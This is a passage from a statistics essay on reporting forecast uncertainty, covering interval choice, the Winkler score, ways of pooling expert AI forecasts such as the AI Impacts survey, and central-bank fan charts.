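An equal-tailed interval can mislead readers of a timeline. If a milestone has the same chance of arriving in any month until it happens, and the average wait is ten years, the equal-tailed 80% interval is about 1 to 23 years. This leaves out the coming year, which is the single most likely year, with a 9.5% chance, and a reader might wrongly conclude that it can be ruled out. The shortest 80% interval, 0 to 16 years, includes it.

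Askanazi and colleagues also give a decision-theoretic argument for the shortest interval. A forecaster who dislikes wide intervals, and whose opponent can punish her without limit if her interval holds less than the stated probability, does best with the narrowest interval that holds exactly that probability. The argument assumes that width is undesirable in itself, which isn't true for the firm. An interval that is $30 million narrower saves the firm no money if it is narrower because it leaves out large losses.

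When a forecast has two peaks, the highest-density region can split into two pieces. For example, a firm's compliance cost might be close to $10 million if a regulation fails and close to $50 million if it passes, with equal chances and a standard deviation of $2 million in each case. The equal-tailed 80% interval and the shortest single interval both run from $8.3 million to $51.7 million, but most of that range is practically impossible. The 80% highest-density region runs from $7.4 million to $12.6 million and from $47.4 million to $52.6 million, so a reader can see that there are two cases to plan for. Rob Hyndman, a statistician who has long recommended these regions, plots an example in R-bloggers' *Visualization of probabilistic forecasts* (2014). His forecasts of a blowfly population develop two peaks after ten steps, and the 50% region splits.

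The shortest interval works worst when a single outcome has a large probability. Four of the AI safety projects that Rethink Priorities modelled have an 80% chance of no effect, so their shortest 80% interval runs from zero to zero. This leaves out the 11% chance of lowering the risk and the 9% chance of raising it. The shortest interval can also leave out the chance that a milestone never arrives. If that chance is 15%, the equal-tailed 80% interval has no final date, so the forecaster has to mention "never", while the shortest interval can end at an ordinary date.

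### Scoring an interval

The usual way to score an interval forecast is the Winkler score, which the statistician Robert Winkler proposed in 1972. For an interval from a to b that should leave out a probability of α, and an outcome y, the score is

(b − a) + (2/α) × (the distance from y to the interval)

The distance is zero if y is inside the interval, and lower scores are better. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so each unit of width adds 1 to the score and each unit of distance adds 10. Setting the upper end a dollar too high therefore adds 1, and setting it a dollar too low adds a net 9. This 9-to-1 ratio is the same as for the firm's cash reserve, so the best upper end is again the 90th percentile. By the same reasoning, the best lower end is the 10th percentile, so a forecaster gets her best expected score by honestly reporting her equal-tailed interval.

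The table scores four intervals that someone who believes the fraud-loss distribution might report as her 80% interval.

| Interval reported | Range ($ million) | Score if the loss is $20 million | Score if the loss is $100 million | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-tailed 80% | 1.5 to 68.4 | 67 | 383 | 180 |
| Shortest 80% | 0.03 to 35.4 | 35 | 682 | 194 |
| Too narrow (25th to 75th percentile) | 3.6 to 27.5 | 24 | 749 | 205 |
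| Too wide (2.5th to 97.5th percentile) | 0.5 to 189 | 189 | 189 | 241 |

If the loss turns out to be $100 million, the equal-tailed interval scores 383 and the shortest scores 682. At $20 million the order is reversed, and each of the two dishonest intervals wins in one of the columns, so a single outcome doesn't show which interval is better. An organiser needs to average the scores over many forecasts rather than count wins. The shortest interval beats the equal-tailed one whenever the loss is below $38.5 million, which happens 82% of the time, but its expected score is worse because it does so badly in the remaining years.

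The score also separates vagueness from error. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) applies it to forecasts of when something will happen and splits it into penalties for width, for predicting too high and for predicting too low. If the outcome is $100 million, the equal-tailed interval's score of 383 consists of 67 for width and 316 for missing the outcome.

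Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, worked out which kinds of interval are elicitable, meaning that some score rewards an honest report of them. The equal-tailed interval is elicitable because each of its ends is a quantile. Many scores reward honest reports of it, but the Winkler score is essentially the only one that treats misses on both sides alike and doesn't change when the interval and the outcome shift by the same amount.

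The Winkler score requires a finite mean. If the fraud loss had a Pareto tail with an exponent of 1, every interval would have an infinite expected score. The organiser could then score the logarithms of the losses, which would still reward the same two percentiles.

The shortest interval is not elicitable for many classes of distributions that forecasters use. One of Brehmer and Gneiting's examples shows why. In forecast A, the loss has an 80% chance of falling between 0 and 1 and a 20% chance of falling between 2 and 5, with all values in each range equally likely. Forecast B is the same except that the 80% chance covers 0 to 2. The shortest 80% interval is 0 to 1 for A and 0 to 2 for B. If a forecaster mixes even a tiny share of B into A, slightly less than 80% remains between 0 and 1, and the shortest interval jumps to 0 to 2.

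Expected scores can't jump like this. Under A, a suitable score would have to favour "0 to 1" by a definite margin. Mixing in a little of B changes that margin only a little, so "0 to 1" would still have the better expected score when the right answer was already "0 to 2".

This example relies on forecast A having no probability between 1 and 2, and Brehmer and Gneiting's more general proof for continuous quantities also needs such gaps. Brehmer and Gneiting leave open whether a score exists if every distribution in the class has a positive density everywhere. Fissler, Frongillo and colleagues (2021) also leave this open in *Forecast evaluation of quantiles, prediction intervals, and other set-valued functionals*, although they conjecture that no score exists for a related class. So a score that rewards the shortest intervals of lognormal forecasts hasn't been proven impossible, but tournament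 organisers currently don't have one.

Comparing widths is not a substitute, because two forecasters who both believe the fraud-loss distribution could report intervals $67 million and $35 million wide. A judge who prefers the narrower of two well-calibrated intervals would wrongly credit the forecaster who reported it with knowing more than the other.

Brehmer and Gneiting found essentially only one suitable score for the modal interval. It gives a point if the interval contains the outcome and nothing otherwise, so a miss of one dollar counts the same as a miss of a billion.

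### When the mean falls outside the interval

A mean reported with an equal-tailed interval may puzzle readers, because the mean can lie outside the interval. The mean of a lognormal forecast is above the 90th percentile whenever s exceeds 2.56. With a median of $10 million and s = 3, the 80% interval runs from $0.2 million to $467 million and the mean is $900 million.

The firm's mean could lie above the interval without any change in its percentiles. If the top 1% of its losses had a Pareto tail with an exponent of 1.05, the interval would still end at $68.4 million, but the mean would be $93 million. Both numbers would be correct, and the forecaster should print both and explain in a sentence that rare, very large losses raise the mean. Widening the interval to include the mean would raise its probability above the 80% on its label.

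### One-sided limits

Many decisions depend on only one end of the interval. The firm's reserve depends only on the 90th percentile. A company with a deadline for a safeguard needs an early percentile of the arrival date, not the late one, which is harder to estimate. In these cases, "a 90% chance that the loss is at most $68.4 million" is clearer than an 80% interval, which leaves readers to work out that only half of the remaining 20% lies above it.

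In some decisions, a miss on one side of the interval is worse than a miss on the other. Askanazi and colleagues describe a version of the Winkler score with a separate penalty for each side. The best interval under this score runs from the quantile at 1/(penalty for outcomes below the interval) to the quantile at 1 − 1/(penalty for outcomes above it). If the penalty is 6.67 per dollar below the interval and 20 per dollar above it, the firm should report the 15th and 95th percentiles. That is still an 80% interval, but it runs from $2.1 million to $118 million and leaves out only 5% of the probability at the high end, where the penalty is larger.

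## Mean or median across many forecasters

Many published AI forecasts come from a group of people. Their publishers must choose how to summarise each person's distribution and, separately, how to combine the forecasts across people, which statisticians call pooling. "The median expert's median" and "the mean of the experts' probabilities" can come from the same survey, but they measure different things.

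Suppose three forecasters estimate how long a milestone will take. Each forecast is lognormal with a log-scale standard deviation of 1, and the medians are 4, 16 and 64 years. The median of those medians is 16 years, which tells a reader what the middle forecaster expects. The three forecasters give a 50%, 8% and 0.3% chance of arrival within four years, which average 20%. A reader who thinks each forecaster is equally likely to be right needs that average to decide whether to prepare for an arrival within four years.

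### Answers in years and answers in probabilities

In October 2023 the research organisation AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The answers are now three years old, so they are more useful as an example of pooling forecasts than as a current forecast.

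One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the probability of its arrival to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The others gave the probability that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the data and published averages of the raw answers.

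| Question | Mean answer | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 41.2 | 5 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 1,310 | 20 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 457,000 | 50 |
| Chance within 10 years | 18.3% | 10% |
| Chance within 20 years | 34.7% | 30% |
| Chance within 40 years | 54.6% | 50% |

The mean of 1,310 years reflects a few enormous answers. The 85th percentile for that question was only 50 years. About 860 people received this version, so a single answer of one million years would add more than 1,100 years to the mean. But one person in 860 can move a mean probability by at most about 0.1 percentage points, because every answer has to lie between 0% and 100%.

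### Averaging probabilities or averaging years

To combine the two kinds of answer, Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a right-skewed curve for positive quantities, to each respondent's three answers. This gave a cumulative curve for each respondent, showing the probability of arrival by each year. They then averaged the probabilities across respondents at each year, and the average curve reached 50% in 2047.

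Adamczewski calls this vertical aggregation because it combines the heights of the curves at a given year. Horizontal aggregation instead combines the years at which the curves reach a given probability. The table shows the results of both methods for the three forecasters with medians of 4, 16 and 64 years.

| Pooling method | 10th percentile (years) | Median (years) | 90th percentile (years) | Chance within four years |
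|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the probabilities at each year | 2.2 | 16 | 116 | 20% |
| Median, by either route | 4.4 | 16 | 58 | 8% |
| Mean of the years at each probability | 7.8 | 28 | 101 | 3% |

Averaging years didn't work for the survey because years have no upper limit, so the largest answers dominated. Adamczewski found that the pooled curve would put any chance of arrival almost infinitely far away. He also considered the geometric mean of the years, but it had its own numerical and conceptual problems.

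The median gives the same curve whether it is taken over the probabilities at each year or over the years at each probability. Adamczewski suspected that this was a theorem but had not tried to prove it. The proof is short for an odd number of forecasters whose curves rise continuously. The median probability at year t is at least p exactly when more than half of the forecasters give at least p by year t. Those forecasters' curves reach p in year t or earlier, so the median year for reaching p is also t or earlier. With an even number of forecasters, the usual median averages the two middle values, and the two methods can give slightly different curves.

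The median also narrows the pooled distribution. In the example, the median is the middle forecaster's curve, and it would stay the same if the other two forecasters had medians of one year and 1,000 years. Averaging the probabilities preserves the disagreement, so it gives an 80% interval of 2.2 to 116 years, compared with 4.4 to 58 years for the median.

For every milestone Adamczewski plotted, the median gave a lower probability than the mean in the early years and a higher one later. When AI Impacts asked about the automation of all occupations, most respondents gave very low probabilities for 2040 and 2060, but a minority gave high ones, which raised the mean. For 2080 and 2100, the answers formed one large cluster near zero and another near one. Neither the mean nor the median is then close to many people's answers, and the median is also unstable, because a few respondents switching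 clusters could move it most of the way from one to the other.

### Adamczewski's dates and the published ones

The questions about occupations and tasks describe almost the same event, but the published 50% dates were 2116 for occupations and 2047 for tasks. Adamczewski treated them as two wordings of one question and pooled the answers with equal weight. He also replaced the gamma distributions with curves that pass exactly through each person's three answers, which made little difference to the result.

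| Forecast | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski's merged question, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The 2110 for occupations comes from Adamczewski's comparison with the published method, and is slightly earlier than the 2116 in the paper.)

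His dates for 20% and 80% are 55 years apart, compared with 79 years for tasks and 792 for occupations. The table doesn't show how much of this narrowing comes from the median, because he merged the questions at the same time. Merging them is also the main reason his 50% date is later than the published date for tasks.

Adamczewski merged the questions because he expected readers to repeat one headline figure whatever the researchers did. Of seven articles he found that cited either result, six gave only the earlier date, which was for tasks. He was much less sure about using the median, rating his confidence that it was an improvement as "very low". He said he chose it only because it gives the same answer in both directions.

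Merging forecasts into one curve mixes real disagreement with the effects of wording. The question format had a large effect. Respondents given fixed probabilities put the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those given fixed years put it 34 years away. AI Impacts had assigned the formats at random, so the two groups probably held similar views.

Adamczewski suggests describing the results in a way that shows much of the disagreement the median hides. In this description, the median expert gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, while the middle half of experts give anything from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103.

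### What the extinction answers show about disagreement

AI Impacts also asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Each respondent saw at most one of three wordings.

| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
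| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

A newspaper could accurately report either 5% or 16% from the first row. The gap shows that the answers are strongly skewed. Half of the respondents gave 5% or less, contributing at most 2.5 percentage points to the mean of 16.2%, so the other half must have given at least 27% on average. Depending on the question's wording, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, so the high mean doesn't come from just a few alarmed respondents.

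The wording of the question also affected the answers. Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause extinction, so the probability of extinction from loss of control should be no higher than the probability of extinction from AI advances overall, but both its mean and its median were higher. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, a modest shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%.

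For one analyst who is unsure about a risk, the mean is the right betting probability. The same reasoning applies to a panel only if the reader thinks each member is equally likely to be right. A reader who thinks the highest or lowest answers are careless has a reason to weight them differently. The median is less sensitive to careless answers at either end, but it gives no extra weight to a well-informed person with good grounds for saying 80% rather than 20%.

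### The geometric mean of odds

Some forecasters pool people's probabilities by averaging the logarithms of their odds, as Bates did with his simulated risks. Adamczewski compares this geometric mean of odds with the ordinary mean for two pairs of forecasts.

| Two forecasts | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1% and 10% | 5.05% | 1.0% |

The lower forecast falls by a factor of ten between the rows. This large difference of opinion barely changes the arithmetic mean, but it lowers the geometric mean of odds by about two thirds. The geometric mean therefore reflects more of the information in an extreme forecast.

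The geometric mean of odds also gives the same result whether forecasters update on new evidence before or after their forecasts are pooled. Suppose the people who gave 1% and 10% both learn something that multiplies their odds by ten. Their probabilities rise to 9.2% and 52.6%, and pooling them with the geometric mean of odds gives 25%. Pooling first and then updating also gives 25%. With the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, updating first gives 31% and pooling first gives 37%.

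The main argument against the geometric mean of odds is that extreme forecasts may be overconfident. Someone who says 0.1% may have excellent evidence or may simply mean "very unlikely", but the pooled forecast is calculated from 0.1% in either case. If one person says 0%, the pooled probability is zero whatever everyone else says, unless someone says 100%, which makes the result undefined.

The method couldn't be used for the AI Impacts survey because many respondents answered 0% or 100%. The choice of method can matter less in smaller groups without such answers. Atkinson fitted a curve to each forecast in one set of AGI forecasts, then pooled them this way. The results were similar to those of the earlier method, with a 50% chance of AGI by 2043.

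An analyst can avoid zeros by winsorising, which means replacing the most extreme answers with less extreme ones, such as 1% for anything lower. But the result depends heavily on the cutoff. For the two questions about human-level AI, Adamczewski found that the arithmetic mean roughly matched the geometric mean of odds with cutoffs at 10% and 90%. He thought these cutoffs were too severe, since survey respondents had been asked for the dates at which they would give probabilities of 10% and 90%.

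Under squared error, the arithmetic mean of several forecasts never scores worse than those forecasts do on average, though it can score worse than the best of them. This is because its error equals the average error of the individual forecasts minus the variance between them. If two people give 20% and 80% and the event happens, their squared errors are 0.64 and 0.04, which average 0.34, while the mean forecast of 50% has an error of 0.25. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2024) extends results about averaging from squared error to a broad family of scores, including scores for whole distributions.

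### How the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel pools its answers

Newer surveys often ask each person for several quantiles, so that readers can separate each person's uncertainty from disagreement between people. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute does this in its monthly survey. The 339 experts who took part in the first three rounds gave a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile for most continuous quantities.

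The headline figure is usually the median of the experts' medians. The paper also includes statements such as "the median expert gives a 25% chance" that a quantity will be below some value, where that value is the median of the experts' 25th percentiles.

The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030. Murphy and colleagues give three ranges around this figure.

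| Range | Share of work hours | Source of the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Median 25th percentile to median 75th percentile | 9% to 28% | Uncertainty within individual forecasts |
| Middle half of the experts' medians | 9% to 30% | Disagreement between experts |
| Middle half of the pooled distribution | 7.3% to 34.6% | Both |

For the pooled distribution, the researchers fitted a curve to each expert's three quantiles and averaged the curves, with weights that made the sample resemble the people they had invited. This is the same as picking an expert at random and then drawing an outcome from that expert's distribution. The tails are the weakest part because nobody gave a quantile below the 25th percentile or above the 75th, so the outer half of each distribution comes from the type of curve the researchers chose. A 95th percentile from this pool would be weak evidence of what the experts believe.

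The variance of the pooled distribution is the average variance of the individual forecasts plus the variance of their means. The first part, individual uncertainty, accounted for 53% of the total in the work-hours forecast and 49% across all such questions. The rest came from disagreement between forecasters, so a report that gives only a typical expert's range leaves out about half of the variance.

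For questions with several mutually exclusive answers, the panel reports means, because the means of the probabilities add up to 100% and the medians may not. Suppose one person assigns 70%, 20% and 10% to slow, moderate and rapid progress, a second assigns 20%, 70% and 10%, and a third assigns 20%, 10% and 70%. The medians are 20%, 20% and 10%, which add up to 50%.

The meaning of a pooled figure also depends on what people were asked to forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute asked what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. Murphy and colleagues first reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the chance of that scenario. But an expert who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. After criticism, the institute revised the paper and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that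 announced it.

A pooled forecast can also change between surveys because different people answer, even if nobody changes their mind. To measure how opinions about AI's impact changed between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' mean forecast for AI by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-level scale of technological importance.

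The median can also hide the forecasts that turn out to be closest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A quarter of the superforecasters had expected at least 60% by 2030. A pooled distribution would have shown that some of the panel thought faster progress was plausible. However, no pooling method can correct an error that nearly everyone shares.

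### Growth forecasts near the trend, with wide tails

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for forecasts about the US economy. Respondents gave a 10th percentile, a median and a 90th percentile for GDP growth, once for their overall forecast and once assuming "rapid" AI progress, in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

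For the headline figures, Karger and colleagues took the median across people separately for each percentile, to reduce the noise in individual answers. To show disagreement, they also fitted a distribution to each person's answers and averaged the distributions. The economists' forecasts for average annual growth from 2025 to 2029 were as follows.

| Forecast | Median | Median 10th to median 90th percentile | Pooled 10th to 90th percentile |
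|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 2.5% | 1.0% to 4.0% | 0.7% to 4.6% |
| Assuming rapid AI progress | 3.3% | 1.2% to 5.5% | 1.2% to 6.4% |

The overall median is barely above the 2.4% average of the previous five years, even though the economists gave, on average, a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress. One reason is that they expected slow adoption, an ageing population and shortages of energy and chips to limit the effect on growth. Their median forecast was only 3.3% even if AI progress was rapid.

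But the overall median would have stayed close to the trend even if the forecasters had expected rapid progress to transform the economy. They gave that scenario a 14% chance on average. If growth in that scenario were certain to exceed growth in every other case, no matter by how much, the overall median would rise only to the 58th percentile of the distribution for the other cases (0.5/0.86 = 0.58). Assuming that distribution is roughly bell-shaped, with the spread that Karger and colleagues estimate for the slow and moderate scenarios, the increase is about 0.3 percentage points. Readers can therefore infer very little from a median near the trend about what the forecasters expect in an unlikely scenario.

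The pooled range for growth is only slightly wider than the range between the median percentiles, because about 84% of the pooled variance came from the economists' own uncertainty and only 16% from differences between them. Disagreement accounted for more of the variance, about 40%, in forecasts of the share of adults who will be working or looking for work in 2050. The median forecast for that share with rapid AI progress was 55%, down from about 62% today. The pooled distribution gave about a one-in-seven chance that the share would fall below 45%.

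Karger and colleagues warn that they did not design the pooled distribution for accuracy. They cite earlier research showing that averaging well-calibrated distributions produces a pool that is not well calibrated. For example, if several forecasters have different evidence and each is suitably uncertain, someone who knew all their evidence should usually be less uncertain than any of them. But the variance of the averaged distribution is never smaller than the average of the forecasters' variances. The same research suggests that combining percentiles may give more accurate forecasts.

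That is a good reason to prefer the medians for a central forecast of growth. It is a weaker reason to use them for the tails, because the narrower range is appropriate only if the differences between forecasters are mostly noise. If some forecasters understand better how AI will affect the economy, and nobody can yet tell which ones, their disagreement is part of the uncertainty a planner faces. Karger and colleagues advise policymakers not to plan only for the median outcome, since forecasts were most uncertain for rapid AI progress, where the stakes for policy are highest. A government deciding whether to prepare for a collapse in employment needs to know the one-in-seven chance as well as the 55%.

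## How central banks and the IPCC choose a central estimate

The economists who forecast US growth answered separately, and researchers decided afterwards how to combine their answers. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee (MPC), the nine people who set UK interest rates, publishes one joint forecast every quarter, so it has to decide in advance what its headline figure means. For most of the past thirty years the Bank has used the mode. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, gives "best estimates" but doesn't tie that term to any one statistic.

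### Building a fan chart

From 1993 to early 1996, the Bank of England drew its inflation forecast as a line inside a shaded area that extended above and below the line by the average past error. Inflation would normally end up outside that area almost half the time. But readers often mistook its edges for upper and lower bounds and paid too much attention to small movements in the line, according to *The Inflation Report projections* (Britton, Fisher and Whitley, 1998). In February 1996 the Bank switched to the fan chart, whose shading gets lighter as outcomes become less likely.

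Each vertical slice through the fan is a probability distribution for inflation in one quarter. The Bank chose a two-piece normal distribution, which joins the left half of one bell curve to the right half of another at a shared peak. If the peak is at µ and the two halves have standard deviations σ₁ (below) and σ₂ (above), the density is

f(x) = C·exp(−(x − µ)²/(2σ₁²)) for x below µ

f(x) = C·exp(−(x − µ)²/(2σ₂²)) for x above µ

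where C = √(2/π)/(σ₁ + σ₂) makes the total probability equal one. Britton and colleagues write the same curve with one variance, σ², and a skewness parameter γ between −1 and 1, so that σ₁² = σ²/(1 − γ) and σ₂² = σ²/(1 + γ).

The committee and the Bank's staff settled the shape in four steps:

1. The MPC agreed on the most likely set of economic assumptions, and the staff ran them through a model. The Bank treated the result, the central projection, as the mode.
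2. The staff measured the forecast errors of the previous ten years, and the MPC decided whether the future looked more or less uncertain than that.
3. For each lopsided risk, the staff reran the model with an alternative assumption, and the MPC gave the alternative a probability. The probability-weighted effects added up to the "balance of risks", which the Bank used as the difference between the mean and the mode.
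4. The staff adjusted the curve until it had the required mode, variance and skew.

In 1997, for example, several building societies became banks and paid their members windfalls. The Bank of England's central view was that people would spend only a small part of the money in the first year, but it thought spending was more likely to be above that amount than below it. Suppose the committee had given a 20% chance to an alternative in which faster spending added 1.5 percentage points to inflation. The mean would then have been 0.3 points above the mode.

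Strictly, the first step is to run the model with each input at its central value. When several independent risks are all skewed upwards, the most likely total is usually higher than the sum of the most likely parts, so the true most likely outcome may have been somewhat above the published line.

In a two-piece normal distribution, the mean exceeds the mode by √(2/π)·(σ₂ − σ₁), and the chance of an outcome below the mode is σ₁/(σ₁ + σ₂). Suppose the mode is 2%, the Bank's current inflation target, with σ₁ = 1 and σ₂ = 2 percentage points. The median is 2.6% and the mean is 2.8%. The central projection is on target even though inflation is twice as likely to be above the target as below it.

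### The bands and Wallis's objection

The staff drew the bands by starting at the mode and moving outwards on both sides, keeping the density equal at the two endpoints. They coloured the central band, which held 10% of the probability, the darkest red, then added paler bands in pairs until the fan covered 90%. At each step, the coloured range was therefore the shortest interval containing that much probability.

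In *Asymmetric density forecasts of inflation and the Bank of England's fan chart*, Wallis (1999) proposed equal-tailed bands instead. For the invented forecast with a mode of 2%, the two methods give these results.

| Band | Equal density (the Bank) | Equal tails (Wallis) |
|---|---|---|
| Darkest 10% | 1.9% to 2.3% | 2.4% to 2.8% |
| Full 90% | 0.4% to 5.3% | 0.6% to 5.6% |

The outer edges of the two versions hardly differ, but the darkest band is in a different place. The Bank's surrounds the inflation target and contains neither the median nor the mean, while Wallis's lies entirely above the target. A reader who looks first at the darkest band would get the impression from the Bank's version that inflation is under control, and from Wallis's that it is likely to overshoot.

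Wallis also objected to leading with the mode. The Bank's aim was stable prices, defined by average inflation over several years, and the mode underestimates that average when the risks are mostly on the upside. Leading with the mode also implies an all-or-nothing loss, which Wallis called unrealistic. Such a loss treats small and large misses alike.

The Bank chose the mode because it comes with a consistent set of assumptions. A committee can debate one scenario for the economy, explain it to the public and check later where it went wrong. A mean averages over many scenarios and may match none of them. That is a good reason to organise the committee's discussion around the mode, but people who plan their wages or savings around the published number need to know how far the mean is from it.

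### The Bernanke review

The skew became more important when inflation surged after the pandemic. Exante Data's *Who knew about the skew?* quotes Deputy Governor Ramsden as saying at a November 2022 press conference that the inflation fan chart had a "historically large skew", which he described as the Bank's way of quantifying the upside risk. The following year the Bank asked former US Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke to review its forecasting.

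In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, Bernanke (2024) recommended abolishing the fan charts. He accepted past forecast errors as a defensible starting point for the charts' width. But he found little or no data or quantitative analysis behind the committee's changes to the width and skew, so those changes gave a false sense of precision. The charts for inflation, growth and unemployment should also be consistent with one another, since an oil shock that raises inflation usually lowers growth. Making them consistent would take hundreds of simulations, which he considered impractical. Most of the journalists and market participants he interviewed said the charts did little to communicate uncertainty, and the media rarely showed them.

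He recommended dropping the mean forecasts too, because the Bank calculated them from the same judgmental skew. He wanted the Bank to replace them with verbal descriptions of the risks, a record of its past errors, and alternative scenarios, each showing what would happen if a particular assumption were wrong.

Bernanke also pointed out that the Bank was using a mean as an input to a forecast of the mode. It assumed that its interest rate would follow the path implied by market prices, which, apart from risk premiums, reflect the mean of what traders expect. He mentioned, as a "radical step", that the Bank could build the whole forecast from means instead.

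Another problem with the mean is that it depends on outcomes outside the fan, which covers only 90% of the probability. In the invented forecast, there is a 6.7% chance that inflation exceeds 5.3%, the top of the fan. If the curve continues as a two-piece normal, inflation averages 6.1% in those cases. If it averaged 10% instead, the mean would rise from 2.8% to about 3.1%, but the chart would look the same.

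These are strong arguments against a skew that nobody can justify, but the judgments may still have had some value. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025) compared the Bank's charts with statistical forecasts that estimate each quantile from data. The inflation fans were fairly well calibrated and the growth fans less so, while the statistical method did better in some respects, especially in the tails. That suggests estimating the skew from data and publishing the method, as an alternative to setting it by judgment or describing it in words.

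### What the Bank publishes now

The Bank of England (2024) promised to act on all twelve of Bernanke's recommendations, but it has kept the fan charts. In *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times*, Dhami, Goldby and colleagues (2025) said the charts would stay "for now", with widths based on past errors, and that the committee would describe the balance of risks in words.

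In April 2026, with energy prices highly uncertain because of conflict in the Middle East, the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) set out three scenarios, A, B and C, and gave no central forecast. In *Central reservations*, Taylor (2026), a member of the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee (MPC), argues that a scenario is always a departure from some baseline, so the central forecast still exists even if the Bank doesn't publish it. He also published the path that the traditional method would have given, which lay between A and B. He cites a warning from Charles Goodhart, a former MPC member, that people tend to take the middle one of an odd number of scenarios as the central case. Anyone who did that in April would have picked B and expected higher inflation than the traditional method would have forecast.

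The Bank of England had resumed publishing a central projection by November, when its *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) gave these figures for annual inflation in the last quarter of each year.

| Projection | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central projection | 3.8% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| Adverse inflation scenario | 4.0% | 5.5% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| Weaker demand scenario | 3.8% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

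The Bank describes its central projection as a reasonable baseline that most of the committee accepts, a vaguer description than "mode". The fan around the projection is meant to contain the outcome 90% of the time, and its darkest band 30% of the time. The Bank bases the fan's width on its forecast errors since 2004, excluding the pandemic, so the fan no longer shows whether the committee thinks the risks are lopsided.

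Readers now have to infer that view from the scenarios and the text. For the end of 2027, the adverse scenario is 1.5 points above the central projection and the weaker-demand scenario only 0.4 points below it, which suggests an upside risk. But the table gives no probabilities. If the central projection has a 50% chance and each scenario 25%, the mean is 4.3%. If the adverse scenario instead has 40% and weaker demand 10%, the mean is 4.6%, and swapping those two weights gives 4.0%. Taylor suggests giving the public some guidance on the probabilities. That would bring back the judgments that Bernanke distrusted, though readers could challenge a stated probability for a described scenario more easily than a skew parameter.

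### The Federal Reserve's median of people

Aikman and Barwell (2026) report that people who follow the Bank closely have also discussed whether it should copy the US Federal Reserve's "dot plot". The Fed keeps its staff's forecast private for five years. Each quarter, it instead publishes anonymous projections from the individual participants in its policy committee, and the headline figure is usually the median of those projections.

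The Fed asks participants for the outcomes they consider most likely, so its headline figure is a median of modes. It is the midpoint of the participants' answers, but the outcome doesn't necessarily have a 50% chance of falling below it. The spread of the dots in the Fed's dot plot shows only how much participants disagree, like the spread of medians in a survey of experts, while the width of a fan chart shows uncertainty about the outcome.

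The medians for different variables may form a combination that no participant projected. Suppose three participants project inflation of 2%, 3% and 4%, with interest rates of 3%, 5% and 4% respectively. The medians are 3% inflation and a 4% interest rate, which none of them projected together. A central projection from one model avoids this problem.

Each participant also assumes the interest rates he or she thinks appropriate, which may not be the rates the committee will choose. Bernanke says the projections don't represent the committee's official view and that the public is sometimes confused about this. He considers the median rate a reasonable forecast if it is close to the committee's consensus. The Fed estimates uncertainty from past forecast errors, as do the European Central Bank and several others listed in *Censored density forecasts*.

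### The IPCC's best estimate of climate sensitivity

IPCC authors assess published studies rather than relying on a single model, and they express their conclusions in terms with fixed meanings. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "very likely" means at least 90%. Up to a third of the probability can therefore lie outside a likely range, and readers can't tell from the term alone how much of it lies above the range.

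The last two assessments of climate sensitivity, the quantity that Weitzman and Nordhaus argued about, show how the IPCC uses these terms.

| Assessment | Best estimate | Likely range | Further limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth (2013) | None | 1.5 to 4.5°C | At most a 5% chance below 1°C and a 10% chance above 6°C |
| Sixth (2021) | 3°C | 2.5 to 4°C | Very likely 2 to 5°C |

The Fifth Assessment gave a range but no best estimate, because different lines of evidence pointed to different values. Any forecaster whose methods give different central estimates can do the same, although readers who need one number will probably take the midpoint, which in this case was also 3°C.

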